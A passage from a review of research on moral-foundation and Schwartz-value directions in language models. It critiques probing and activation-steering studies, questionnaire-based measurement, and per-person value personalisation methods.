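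Yu and colleagues conclude that care and sanctity are each separate from the other foundations, while fairness, loyalty and authority form a cluster. The same pattern appears in OLMo-2 1B. At the eighth layer, the three pairs among fairness, loyalty and authority have an average cosine of 0.31, compared with 0.24 for the other seven pairs among the five original foundations. At the last layer, the averages are 0.35 and 0.21. The two studies used different models, texts and measures, so this agreement is more persuasive than any of the results for the individualizing and binding groups.

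Part of the conflict with the theory may come from how researchers define fairness. If most of Yu and colleagues' fairness examples are about cheats and people who don't do their share, they mainly concern proportionality. We would then expect fairness to be close to loyalty and authority, if proportionality counts as a binding foundation. We can't tell whether this explains part of the conflict, because Yu and colleagues use a single fairness category.

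Yu and colleagues suggest instead that pre-training and later alignment training both reward compliance, which brings fairness, loyalty and authority closer together. Alignment training can't be the main cause, because the pattern also appears in base models. They also note that in human data, the links between foundations vary between societies and no grouping holds everywhere. A model without the two groups may therefore still resemble people.

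### Too few foundations to test

A label-permutation test would compare the theory's division with all the possible divisions into groups of the same sizes. With so few foundations, there are very few divisions to try:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\binom{6}{3}=10,\qquad \binom{6}{2}=15,\qquad \binom{5}{2}=10$$

The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.10 for Reblitz-Richardson's three-three split, 0.067 for Abootorabi and colleagues' two-four split, and 0.10 for Yu and colleagues' two-three split. None of the studies could reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the theory were right. Reblitz-Richardson reports p-values of 0.40 to 0.80 in OLMo-2 1B and describes them as a lack of evidence for the groups, not as evidence against them. Abootorabi and colleagues give no p-value for their separation.

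Without liberty, the theory's division ranks first of ten at the first layer of OLMo-2 1B (p = 0.1) and second at the eighth and last layers (p = 0.2 at both). The division that ranks first at those two layers puts care and sanctity on one side and fairness, loyalty and authority on the other. Five directions are too few to determine which of these two divisions is right.

Testing more layers of one model won't help much, because neighbouring layers have similar activations for the same texts. Testing more models would help if they were independent. If the theory's division ranked first of ten in two independent models, the combined p-value would be 0.01. But developers train most models on much the same web text, and researchers usually test them on the same examples. A finer list of concerns would also help. Eight concerns divide into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the smallest possible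 p-value would be 0.029.

### Directions for moral dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also extracted directions from the dilemma stories, in which two foundations conflict. In one story that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony. The six foundations make 15 pairs, each with 20 stories and their neutral twins. For each pair, a linear probe trained on these texts gives a dilemma direction.

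If a model represented a dilemma as a mixture of its two foundations, the dilemma direction $d$ would lie in the plane that the two foundation directions span. With $d$ scaled to length 1, the share of its squared length in that plane is

$$S=\|\mathrm{proj}_{A,B}\,d\|^2$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two foundation directions. In OLMo-2 1B, $S$ averages 0.118, so the two foundations explain about 12% of a dilemma direction. A random direction would score about 0.001, but this is too easy a comparison because all the moral directions share a component. The better baseline is the plane of two foundations that the dilemma doesn't involve, which explains 4.4%. In terms of angles, a dilemma direction has a cosine of roughly 0.27 with each of its own foundations and 0.17 with each of the others.

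Those percentages come from the best layer for each dilemma, which inflates them a little. Averaged over all layers, they are 9.1% and 3.9%. OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE show similar gaps.

Dilemmas that share a foundation also have more similar directions. At the fourteenth layer, pairs such as care against fairness and care against loyalty have an average cosine of 0.273, while pairs with no foundation in common average 0.196. With fifteen directions, there are enough ways to shuffle the labels for a meaningful test, which gives a p-value of 0.0001. This is the study's best evidence that its directions capture something specific to each foundation, because a general moral component would raise both averages.

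About 88% of each dilemma direction remains unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson takes this part to represent the conflict itself, including tension and trade-offs. But some of it is style, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the foundation sentences are plain statements. Estimating each dilemma direction from only 16 training pairs also adds noise. A useful control would be stories in which both foundations favour the same action, such as a nurse who spares a patient pain by following protocol. If the unexplained part represents conflict, directions from these stories should lack it.

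The two foundations contribute about equally to the explained part in 14 of the 15 dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model keeps both moral claims in tension and has not yet settled on a judgement. But every story involves both foundations and the experiment doesn't elicit a verdict, so roughly equal contributions are unsurprising whatever verdict the model would give.

### Separate directions and moral pluralism

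Yu and colleagues apply their results to a dispute about human morality. Pluralists such as Haidt believe that people have several distinct moral concerns. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue, on Yu and colleagues's account, that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm between people. Yu and colleagues say that separable directions support the pluralists. Their argument needs roughly four premises:

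1. If morality came down to harm, a model trained on human writing would represent all moral concerns along a single direction.
2. Models have a separable direction for each foundation.
3. Models learned this structure from human moral writing, so the writing itself has several dimensions.
4. The structure of moral writing reflects how people make moral judgements.

The second premise is only partly true. Yu and colleagues' main results compare each foundation with breaches of social norms, and a single direction for wrongness could account for all five results. The distances they report between foundations are more relevant, but loyalty and authority are barely separated. The OLMo cosines, however, are evidence against a single direction. Together, the two studies support several moral directions, though perhaps fewer than five.

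The first premise is the weakest, because the harm account explains why people condemn an act, and that is compatible with their telling different kinds of acts apart. Someone who thinks arson and tax fraud are both wrong because they hurt people will still describe them in different words, and a model trained on those descriptions will represent them differently. Distinct topics routinely separate in activation space. Tense and formality, for example, have nearly perpendicular directions, and nobody treats that as evidence about human psychology. Both sides of the dispute should therefore expect separate directions.

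The matched sentences partly address this objection. If the loyalty direction only reflected the topic of friendship, comparing a sentence about betraying a friend with a neutral sentence about the same friend would remove most of the direction. The foundations still have distinct directions after this comparison, so topic alone doesn't explain their separation. But the moral sentences also describe different kinds of acts, such as betrayal and disobedience, and Schein and Gray can accept that a model distinguishes those.

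The published cosines provide a better argument for pluralism. In OLMo-2 1B, care is the foundation least similar to the rest at all three layers with published figures. At the eighth layer, it has an average cosine of 0.23 with the other five foundations, while loyalty and authority each have 0.29. If harm were the common core of morality, we might expect care to be the most similar to the rest, because it is the foundation most directly concerned with harm. This is still weak evidence. The care direction may mostly reflect physical suffering, which is narrower than the harm that Schein and Gray have in mind. It is also the least stable of the six directions, and noise lowers its cosines.

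On the fourth premise, Yu and colleagues warn in their appendix against reading the distances between foundations as a direct test of human moral cognition. They say the distances describe how particular kinds of training reorganise moral concerns in models. This more cautious reading fits the evidence better than the claim in their conclusion that the results support pluralism.

A more direct test would use acts that people have rated separately for harm and wrongness, including some that many people condemn but consider harmless, such as burning a flag in private. A researcher could find the direction that tracks the harm ratings, remove it from the activations, and check whether the remaining activations still predict the wrongness ratings. If they do, harm alone doesn't account for how the model represents wrongness.

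## Steering and questionnaire answers

The easiest way to test whether a value direction affects a model's output is to give the model a questionnaire with and without steering and compare the scores. Han and colleagues do this with Schwartz's values, and Yu and colleagues do it with the moral foundations. The scores mostly change as the researchers expect. These changes are harder to interpret, because a model could rate a portrait of an independent person more highly without giving more independent-minded advice.

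### Giving a questionnaire to a steered model

Each prompt contains a questionnaire item, such as a PVQ portrait, and the possible answers. Han and colleagues use the 40-item and 57-item versions of the PVQ. They average the results over three prompt wordings because a model's rating can depend on the wording. In a separate test, the model responds to the 40-item version in its own words, and GPT-4o scores the responses from 0 to 10.

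Yu and colleagues never ask the model to write an answer. They take the probabilities $p(t)$ that the model gives to the five possible ratings on the MFQ-2 and compute the expected rating:

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{5} t\,p(t)$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25 to the ratings 1 to 5 on an item about care. The score is the probability-weighted average, 3.70. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.03, 0.07, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.35, the score rises to 3.97. The most likely rating is 4 both times, so comparing only the top answers would show no change. Using the average picks up small effects, but some may be too small to matter to a user.

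The two studies also steer differently. Han and colleagues add the vector at every token, while Yu and colleagues add it only at the last token of the prompt. Activations are much longer in some models than in others, so the same steering strength can be a hard push in one model and a light one in another. Yu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction $\rho$ of the average activation length $\bar r$ at that layer:

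$$\alpha=\rho\,\bar r$$

If the average length is 50, a $\rho$ of 0.1 adds a vector of length 5. The average comes from 10,000 web documents, and the experiments use seven values of $\rho$ between -0.20 and 0.20.

### Value vectors on the PVQ

The table gives Han and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a steering strength of 4. Each figure is the change in the score for the value they steered towards, averaged over Schwartz's ten values. The five languages are English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, and all the vectors come from English text. Each remainder is what is left of one vector after removing the part that lies along the other vector.

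| Vector added | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free-form, English | Free-form, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.74 | +1.03 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic remainder | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.57 | +0.48 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 | +0.52 |

Steering seems to change a model's questionnaire answers far more than its free-form answers. On the English questionnaire, which is scored from 1 to 6, the intrinsic and prompted vectors move the score by 37% and 49% of the five-point range. In free-form answers, they move it by only 10% and 11%.

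These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the maximum possible increase may differ between the formats. In a related test at strength 5, the unsteered model's average PVQ rating was 2.92, which is 3.08 points below the maximum. If the unsteered rating was the same in the main test, the prompted vectors achieved 79% of the possible increase. Han and colleagues don't give the unsteered model's free-form score in their main results. If it were 7 out of 10, the same vectors would have achieved 37% of the possible increase, so the gap between the formats would be smaller but still large.

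Han and colleagues use such a ceiling to explain why some values are harder to steer than others. Across several models, a value's unsteered score correlates negatively with the change from steering (-0.66 for intrinsic vectors and -0.74 for prompted ones). But the change is the steered score minus the unsteered score, so a negative correlation is expected even without a ceiling. If steered and unsteered scores were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the correlation would be $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about -0.71. A ceiling is still likely, since prompted vectors at strength 5 raise the average score to 5.76 out of 6, but the correlations add little evidence for it.

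On the English questionnaire, the prompted remainder raises the score by 1.31 and the intrinsic remainder raises it by 0.23. In free-form answers, their effects are about equal. The prompted vectors are therefore stronger mainly when the model has to choose a rating. This fits the earlier finding that they contain a general tendency to comply, which would help the model pick the answer someone seems to want but would affect the content of its prose less.

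### Choosing the layer on the test itself

For each value and each type of vector, Han and colleagues tried steering strengths from 1 to 10 at every layer and kept the layer with the highest average PVQ score. They then took the highest strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than 5 points. Because they chose the layer using the same questionnaire on which they report results, those results look better than they would on new items.

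Choosing the layer and reporting the score on the same items is unlikely to explain much of a 1.86-point rise. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 19 of the 20 chosen layers lie between 12 and 15, so steering seems to have a real effect in that region. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the chosen layers range from 0 to 27, which looks more like noise. A simple remedy would be to choose the layer using half of the items and report the score on the other half.

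The free-form test doesn't solve the problem, because it reuses the PVQ's portraits. Value Portrait, a benchmark that some of the same researchers published in 2025, is a better check. Each of its 284 items pairs a real user's message with a chatbot response and is labeled with the values it relates to. The model rates from 1 to 6 how similar the response is to its own thinking. Han and colleagues find that both kinds of vector also work on this benchmark, and that prompted vectors are slightly stronger. The items resemble ordinary chatbot use more than the PVQ does, but the model is still rating text it was given.

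### When the two formats disagree

The translations partly test whether the vectors depend on English wording. English word forms alone can't explain the results in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the prompted vectors raise the questionnaire score by 1.49 points (Chinese) to 2.71 points (Spanish), and the intrinsic vectors raise it by 1.29 (Korean) to 2.13 (Spanish).

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are stranger. When Han and colleagues doubled the strength of the model's prompted vectors, the questionnaire scores fell in all five languages, while the free-form scores rose in English, Chinese and Spanish and fell slightly in French and Korean. The table shows the English and Chinese results.

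| Test in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, English | +1.73 | +1.02 |
| Free-form, English | +0.45 | +0.88 |
| Questionnaire, Chinese | +1.36 | -1.71 |
| Free-form, Chinese | +0.41 | +0.52 |

At strength 4, the same vectors make the model rate the values as less important on the Chinese questionnaire but present them as more important in its Chinese prose. One possible reason is that strong steering damages the model's use of the rating scale before it damages the theme of its writing. The prompted remainder is a shorter vector and so steers the model less strongly, and it still raises the Chinese questionnaire score by 1.39 points at strength 4.

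In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, all four vectors lower the Korean questionnaire score by 1.38 to 1.61 points at strength 2, but the free-form scores barely change. Steering has most likely disrupted the task, since the vectors lower the score by similar amounts despite having very different effects in other tests. A researcher who saw only the questionnaire scores might have concluded that the directions were reversed in Korean.

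Han and colleagues also tried other ways of building the vectors. When they used the weights of a linear probe instead of a difference in means, the gain from intrinsic vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 2.41 to 1.72 points, although the probes classified the activations well. If the vectors were scaled to similar lengths, then the best direction for reading a value is not necessarily the best for steering towards it.

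In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, intrinsic vectors from all the tokens of an answer raised the score by 1.42 points, while vectors from only the middle five tokens lowered it by 1.41. This is a useful control because it shows that not every added vector raises the ratings.

Scaling up individual neurons has smaller effects. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, multiplying the activity of the shared neurons by 7 raised the English score by 1.28 points, compared with 0.66 for the prompted-unique neurons and 0.03 for the intrinsic-unique ones. There are also more shared neurons, which may explain part of the difference.

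### Foundation directions on the MFQ-2

Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along five foundation directions, giving 70 model-foundation pairs. For each pair, they fitted a straight line to the changes in MFQ-2 score at the seven steering strengths. In 68 pairs, the score rose with strength at the chosen layer, and the line explained at least 90% of the variation.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because option probabilities change smoothly as the activation changes, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. Steering along a random direction would therefore also tend to change the score almost linearly, raising it at some layers and lowering it at others. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise among those that passed their linearity test. With dozens of layers, a random direction might well pass at one of them. Steering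 along random directions of the same length would show how much steeper the real slopes are, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

The effects are also modest. Yu and colleagues give slopes of 1.42 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2.62 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which appear to be averages over the foundations. At the maximum $\rho$ of 0.20, these slopes give changes of 0.28 and 0.52 points, or 7% and 13% of the range of the 1-to-5 scale. The much larger changes on the PVQ came from a different kind of vector, added at every token, and from a rule that tolerated more damage. No model that Yu and colleagues checked lost more than 2.25 points on MMLU within their range of strengths.

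Steering changes the scores for some moral foundations much more than others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering towards authority moves the authority score only 17% as much as steering towards care moves the care score. Yet authority was the easiest foundation to recognise in Reddit posts, at least in the base models, so a direction that detects a foundation relatively well may still have little effect on questionnaire answers.

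The two pairs that failed are care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B. Without steering, this model scores 26% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A model of this size should do far better. Yu and colleagues score MMLU from option probabilities, as they do the MFQ-2. This method probably doesn't suit the model, so its MFQ-2 scores are doubtful too, including those for the three foundations that passed.

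### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Yu and colleagues repeated the MFQ-2 test using a direction that combined the ten SAE features closest to each foundation. This direction's effect was at least as steep as that of the difference in means in 17 of the 20 pairings of four models with five foundations. Both directions have length 1, so vector length can't explain the advantage. The researchers conclude that the features help cause the model's moral behaviour and don't just correlate with moral text.

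They suggest that the dense direction averages out some of the relevant parts, especially for authority and loyalty, which barely respond to it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the SAE direction also damages that model more. At the largest steering strengths, positive or negative, it lowers the MMLU score by about 3.4 points, while the dense direction lowers it by at most 0.6. This damage could explain some of the SAE direction's extra effect on the MFQ-2.

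Some features have doubtful labels, such as the authority feature that responds to "assistant" in job titles, which makes the result harder to interpret. If such features contribute to the steering, the effect is hard to attribute to moral content. To test this, researchers could remove the doubtful features from the sum, or steer with the ten sanctity features and see whether the care score rises as much as it does with the care features.

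### From foundations to Schwartz's values and politics

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues run a more demanding test. They subtract the average activation on authority vignettes from the average on care vignettes, steer along the resulting direction, and measure the effect on the 21-item PVQ and a question about political views. Research on people suggests that moving towards care should raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the model describe itself as more liberal. They choose the layer using the MFQ-2, so they don't tune it on either of the new tests.

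They also centre the PVQ scores, so steering that only made the model agree more with every portrait would not change the centred scores. This makes the appendix better evidence than the main MFQ-2 result, for which the paper describes no centring.

| Outcome when steering towards care | Predicted change | Models that moved as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | up | 11 of 14 |
| Benevolence | up | 11 of 14 |
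| Self-transcendence (the group) | up | 10 of 14 |
| Tradition | down | 11 of 14 |
| Conformity | down | 10 of 14 |
| Conservation (the group) | down | 11 of 14 |
| Conservative self-description | down | 4 of 14 |

Yu and colleagues report that 76% of the 84 results for Schwartz's values have the right sign. But these results are far from independent, since the score for self-transcendence is the average of universalism and benevolence, and conservation includes tradition and conformity. It is safer to count models rather than results. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least 10 of 14 would move as predicted about 9% of the time, and at least 11 about 3% of the time. This calculation still overstates the evidence, because the 14 models are seven pairs of closely related ones.

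Counting signs also hides how small some changes are. The slope for benevolence in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B counts as a success, but it is only 0.001, a change of 0.0002 points at the maximum strength. The largest slope in the predicted direction, -1.205 for conformity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a change of about a quarter of a point at that strength. In the base version of Mistral-7B, all seven outcomes moved opposite to the predicted direction.

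Steering towards care did not consistently make models more liberal, as expected, on the political question, where the model rates its views from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Four models became more liberal, six became more conservative, and four showed no measurable change. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in a single question and to training that discourages chatbots from taking political positions. That training could explain the four models that didn't change, which are all instruction-tuned. It can't explain why four of the six others became more conservative, because those four are base models.

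### Does the model just agree more?

In the researchers' scoring of both questionnaires, agreeing with an item raises the score for its value or foundation. A vector that made a model agree with every item would therefore seem to work for any value or foundation. The PVQ averages reported for steered models, such as 5.76 out of 6, are raw ratings, so they don't rule out this possibility.

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards self-direction, and its average rating of the self-direction portraits rises from 3 to 5. If its ratings of the other portraits stay at 3, self-direction has become more important relative to the other values, but if they also rise to 5, the centred score for self-direction doesn't change. Studies should report the ratings for all ten values so that readers can do this calculation.

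Another check would be to add reversed items. For example, the questionnaire could include both a portrait of a woman who wants to plan her own work and one of a woman who is happiest when others plan it for her. A real shift towards self-direction should raise the first rating and lower the second, while a general tendency to agree would raise both. Neither study's main steering results include such items.

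The prompted vectors are especially suspect because two of the five kinds of system prompt that Han and colleagues used to make the model express a value look like completed questionnaires. One describes a person who scores 6 out of 6 for the value, and the other asks whether the model prioritises the value and supplies the answer "Strongly agree". Both groups of answers used to compute a prompted vector come from the same mix of prompts, so the subtraction should remove most of the effect of the questionnaire format. Some will remain if the model expresses the value more often after one kind of prompt than another. The intrinsic vectors involve no such prompts and still raise the English score by 1.86 points, so the format of the prompts can't be the main explanation for the effect of steering on the score.

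### Shared vocabulary

Another possibility is that the direction and the questionnaire only share a topic. The system prompts define stimulation as valuing "excitement, novelty, and challenge in life", and a portrait for stimulation will describe someone who seeks much the same things. Steering towards stimulation makes words about novelty and excitement more likely, and the model may then rate a portrait full of such words as more like itself. In that case, the higher rating would not show that the model's priorities have changed.

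The results in other languages don't show whether the questionnaire measures a value or only a topic, because a multilingual model can connect the Spanish word for "novelty" with the English one. Value Portrait is more helpful, since its items are responses to ordinary messages and needn't name a value. The best control would use items that share a value's vocabulary but not the value. For security, one could ask the model how much it resembles a man who writes novels about burglars and fire alarms. If steering towards security raised that rating as much as it raised the rating for a man who avoids danger, the questionnaire would be measuring the topic rather than the value.

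### Whether the questionnaires suit models at all

All these tests assume that a model's rating means roughly what a person's rating means. At a minimum, the model should give the same answer when a question is asked in a different way. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested this with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, comparing models' answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

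Large models were more consistent than the researchers expected, and at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. The models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. The models tested are now old, but the result is evidence against the view that models' answers about values are arbitrary.

Questionnaire answers may be less reliable in the steering studies, many of which use small models. Moore and colleagues describe earlier work in which adding a space at the end of a question had big effects on personality tests, though only in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Han and colleagues' three main models are in that range, with between 1.5 and 8 billion. Moore and colleagues also found that some of their smaller models favoured answers in particular positions on the list. Subtracting the unsteered score mostly removes the effect of a fixed preference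 like this, but if steering changes the preference, the result will look like a change in values.

Consistent answers are also not enough, because a model could give the same rating to every paraphrase of a portrait and act on entirely different priorities. Psychologists trust the PVQ partly because people's scores fit with other facts about them, such as how religious they are. Researchers can't assume the same of models. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Abdurahman and colleagues that found weak relationships of this kind in models, and too little variation between answers. They also cite a paper by Nunes and colleagues that found gaps between the abstract moral principles that models endorse and their judgements of concrete cases. If unsteered models have such gaps, steering could change whether a model endorses a principle without changing its judgements.

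## Steering and value-laden choices

Steering the model towards self-direction could have several effects in the case of the user whose parents want her to take over the family shop. The model could write more about freedom but still recommend that she work in the shop for a trial year. It could become more likely to classify her problem as one about independence. It could advise her to refuse. If it played her in a story and had to choose what she does next, it could turn the shop down.

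Steering might change whether a model sounds as if it holds a value, how it judges a case, how it advises a user or how it acts in a task. A result for one of these outcomes doesn't establish the others, but researchers tend to describe them all as changes in a model's values or behaviour. Even when they ask a model for advice, they mostly score how strongly the advice expresses a value.

### Sounding as if the model holds a value

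Han and colleagues tested their value vectors on 2,973 dilemmas that GPT-4o wrote on 30 topics, such as money and family. They told GPT-4o to convey each dilemma's value through the story without naming it. They kept the layers and steering strengths they had chosen on the PVQ instead of tuning them on the dilemmas, which makes the dilemmas a fairer test than the questionnaire.

GPT-4o-mini judges whether the steered or the unsteered model's answer expresses the target value more strongly, or declares a tie. Han and colleagues plot the shares of wins, ties and losses for each value and conclude that both intrinsic and prompted vectors make the model express the target values more.

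The judge is instructed to consider only the expression of the value, so a win doesn't mean that the model decided differently. If the steered answers win 60 dilemmas out of 100, tie in 30 and lose 10, the two models might still recommend the same action in all 100.

In an example from Han and colleagues, steering makes a model's advice firmer but leaves the recommended actions much the same. Emily leads a software team close to a deadline and must decide whether to ask Jake, who has problems at home, to work overtime. The unsteered model suggests talking to him, offering flexible hours, sharing out his work and extending the deadline. Steered with the intrinsic benevolence vector, the model says outright that Emily should not ask him, then suggests flexible hours, counselling or time off, and a new timeline.

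The judge's verdicts are also fairly noisy. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models as judges and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for intrinsic vectors and 0.43 for prompted ones, although the overall trends stayed the same. The published prompt puts the unsteered answer before the steered one. Unless the researchers also ran the comparison in the reverse order, a judge that tends to pick the second answer would inflate every vector's win rate.

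To count changed decisions, researchers could have a judge that doesn't know the target value record the action each answer recommends. They could then report how often the steered and unsteered answers recommend different actions.

### Judging a case

Zhang and colleagues steered six models along their probe directions while the models read a text, then asked them whether the text was related to a given value. Their main example is equality in Qwen3-8B. When the text describes concrete events, the average probability of "yes" is near 50% without steering, falls when they subtract the equality direction and rises when they add it. When the text explains values in the abstract, the average stays at about 50% at every steering strength from -1 to 1. They report the same pattern in the other five models.

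This is judgement only in a narrow sense, because the model classifies whether an event relates to equality, not whether anyone in it acted well. The result is useful because it shows that the direction affects the model's answer, though it is unsurprising that adding the equality direction while the model processes a text makes it detect more equality there.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values are "stable representational anchors" that steering can't easily move. A ceiling effect would explain the result more simply, because the model was already nearly certain about most of the abstract texts, and it is hard to raise a probability close to 1 or lower one close to 0. The researchers removed near-certain cases from the events but not from the abstract texts.

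The effect of a ceiling is easy to calculate. Let $z$ be how far the unsteered model leans towards "yes" and $s$ the push from steering. The probability of a "yes" is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z+s)}}$$

When the model gives an event a 50% probability, $z$ is 0, and steering that adds 1 to $z$ raises the probability to 73%. If half of the abstract texts have a $z$ of 6 and the other half have a $z$ of -6, the same steering raises the probability from 99.75% to 99.91% in the first half and from 0.25% to 0.67% in the second. The average then rises from 50% to 50.3%, an effect about 80 times smaller.

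Zhang and colleagues note that the abstract texts are polarised and may lie in regions where steering has hardly any visible effect. But the polarisation may only mean that the question was easy. They built the explanations from sentences like one about patriotism uniting diverse populations and one about children playing beside a pond, and any competent model can tell which is related to patriotism.

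Steering at a badly matched layer is a less likely explanation, because the researchers chose the layer where the probe best predicted scores on abstract explanations, which should favour abstract texts if anything. However, the best layer for reading a value may not be the best for changing it. The model might answer the abstract question by matching the word "patriotism" in the text with the same word in the question, and much of this matching could happen at other layers.

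Steering at other layers would test that possibility. Researchers could test the ceiling explanation by restoring the events about which the model was nearly certain. If steering doesn't affect those either, the difference is not due to abstraction. The ceiling explanation is more plausible for now because it requires only the filtering that Zhang and colleagues describe.

### Advising a user with ConVA

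Jin and colleagues designed ConVA to steer the model only when a question calls for it, and no more strongly than necessary. A separate classifier, built on the small language model DeBERTa, scores how closely the user's message relates to human values. If the score is below a threshold, the model runs without steering.

If the gate opens, ConVA checks each token's activation $h$ with the value's linear probe, which has weights $w$ and constant $c$. A token that already reaches a target probability $P_0$ is left alone. Otherwise, ConVA adds the value direction, which is $w$ scaled to length 1, with the strength

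$$\alpha=\frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}-w\cdot h-c}{\|w\|}$$

This is the smallest push that brings the probe's output up to $P_0$. Suppose $P_0$ is 0.9, so the logarithm is 2.2, and $w$ has length 2. If $w\cdot h+c$ is -1 for a token, the strength is (2.2 + 1)/2, or 1.6. ConVA repeats this at every layer where the probe is accurate enough, except the last five, because changes there tend to make the text less fluent.

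The test has 100 open-ended questions for each of Schwartz's ten values. The control success rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o classifies as prioritising the value. Jin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 29.6%, which would raise a success rate of 60% to about 78%. For every value, at least 97% of the answers were fluent.

ConVA has a larger advantage in human ratings of Llama-2-7b-chat. Averaged over three raters, the success rate was 83% for ConVA, 49% for adding a difference in means at a fixed strength, and 38% for telling the model to play someone who holds the value. The fixed-strength method was also less fluent. About 86% of its answers passed for fluency, and its errors included writing "holays" for "holidays".

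These questions are closer to real requests for advice than questionnaire items are. In one example, a user asks whether to celebrate traditional holidays even if this means neglecting more personal or modern celebrations. The unsteered model lists pros and cons. When steered towards tradition with ConVA, it responds that the holidays are a source of joy and that it is important to honour them and keep sharing them. The advice changes, but the steered answer ignores the other celebrations, so a model can apparently be scored as successful by leaving out one side of the trade-off.

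#### What the gate protects

Jin and colleagues tested the gate on four MMLU subjects that they consider unrelated to the ten values: jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics, though the last seems related to values. The unsteered model scored 47.6%. Steering without the gate cut this to 27.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. ConVA with the gate scored 45.5%.

The gate prevents about 90% of the loss, but only by switching steering off. Many requests for advice involve both values and facts, such as whether to lend a brother money when the loan might have tax consequences. The gate should turn steering on for such a question, so the model would have to get the tax rules right while steered. A fluency check won't catch a well-written mistake about tax. Factual questions embedded in personal dilemmas would test factual accuracy under steering better than astronomy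 questions do.

#### Prompts that urge the opposite value

In another experiment, the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the target value, and ConVA then steered towards that value. Success rates were no worse than without this prompt, and they were slightly higher when the prompt supported the value instead.

This robustness follows largely from the formula, which adjusts the strength to the prompt instead of keeping it fixed. If the hostile prompt lowers $w\cdot h+c$ from -1 to -3 in the example above, the strength rises from 1.6 to 2.6 and the probe's output still reaches 0.9.

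Jin and colleagues present this as protection against malicious prompts, but the formula doesn't distinguish those from legitimate ones. If a user says she is tired of her family's customs and wants a small secular wedding, her prompt also lowers the tradition probe's output, so ConVA would steer more strongly towards tradition. A developer would need another way to decide whose instructions steering may override.

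### Steering against fine-tuning for a person's priorities

People usually care about several values at once, and advice should reflect how they rank them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to match a model's advice to each person's priorities. They selected 152 varied profiles from 959 people in a nationally representative US sample who had completed the 57-item PVQ. They also had a language model write 1,501 first-person scenarios in which two values conflict.

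They compared methods that target particular values with three baselines: no personalisation, demographic details in the prompt, and the person's full value profile in the prompt. The targeted methods include activation steering and LoRA-DPO, a form of fine-tuning. LoRA adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains those weights on pairs of answers for each value, so that the model comes to prefer the answer that expresses the value over the one that does not. Steering computes a vector for each value from short pairs built from the same scenarios.

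In each scenario, the system targets the two values with the highest $u \times r$, where $u$ is the person's centred PVQ score for the value and $r$ is the value's relevance to the scenario, which a language model rates as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table applies this to an invented profile for the woman with the family shop.

| Value | Her centred score $u$ | Relevance $r$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
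| Tradition | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Benevolence | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Security | -0.8 | 1 | -0.8 |

Steering toward both self-direction and tradition, which lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, means adding a vector for each to the model's activations. If each vector has length 1 and their cosine similarity is -0.3, the sum extends only 0.7 along each direction, compared with 1 for either vector alone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that conflicting vectors may partly cancel. They stopped at two values because adding more diluted each direction and risked making the text unstable.

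They also wrote a short prompt that names the two target values and asks the model to give little weight to relevant values that the person ranks low. They tested five targeted methods: the prompt alone, steering with and without the prompt, and LoRA-DPO with and without the prompt.

GPT-4o-mini scores each answer from 1 to 6 for every value. The answer's match with the profile is the rank correlation between these scores and the person's priorities, using only the values relevant to the scenario. GPT-4o separately scores the answer's reasoning from 1 to 5. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 20,064 answers for each personalised method.

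| Method | Match with profile | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Short prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering and short prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA-DPO and short prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

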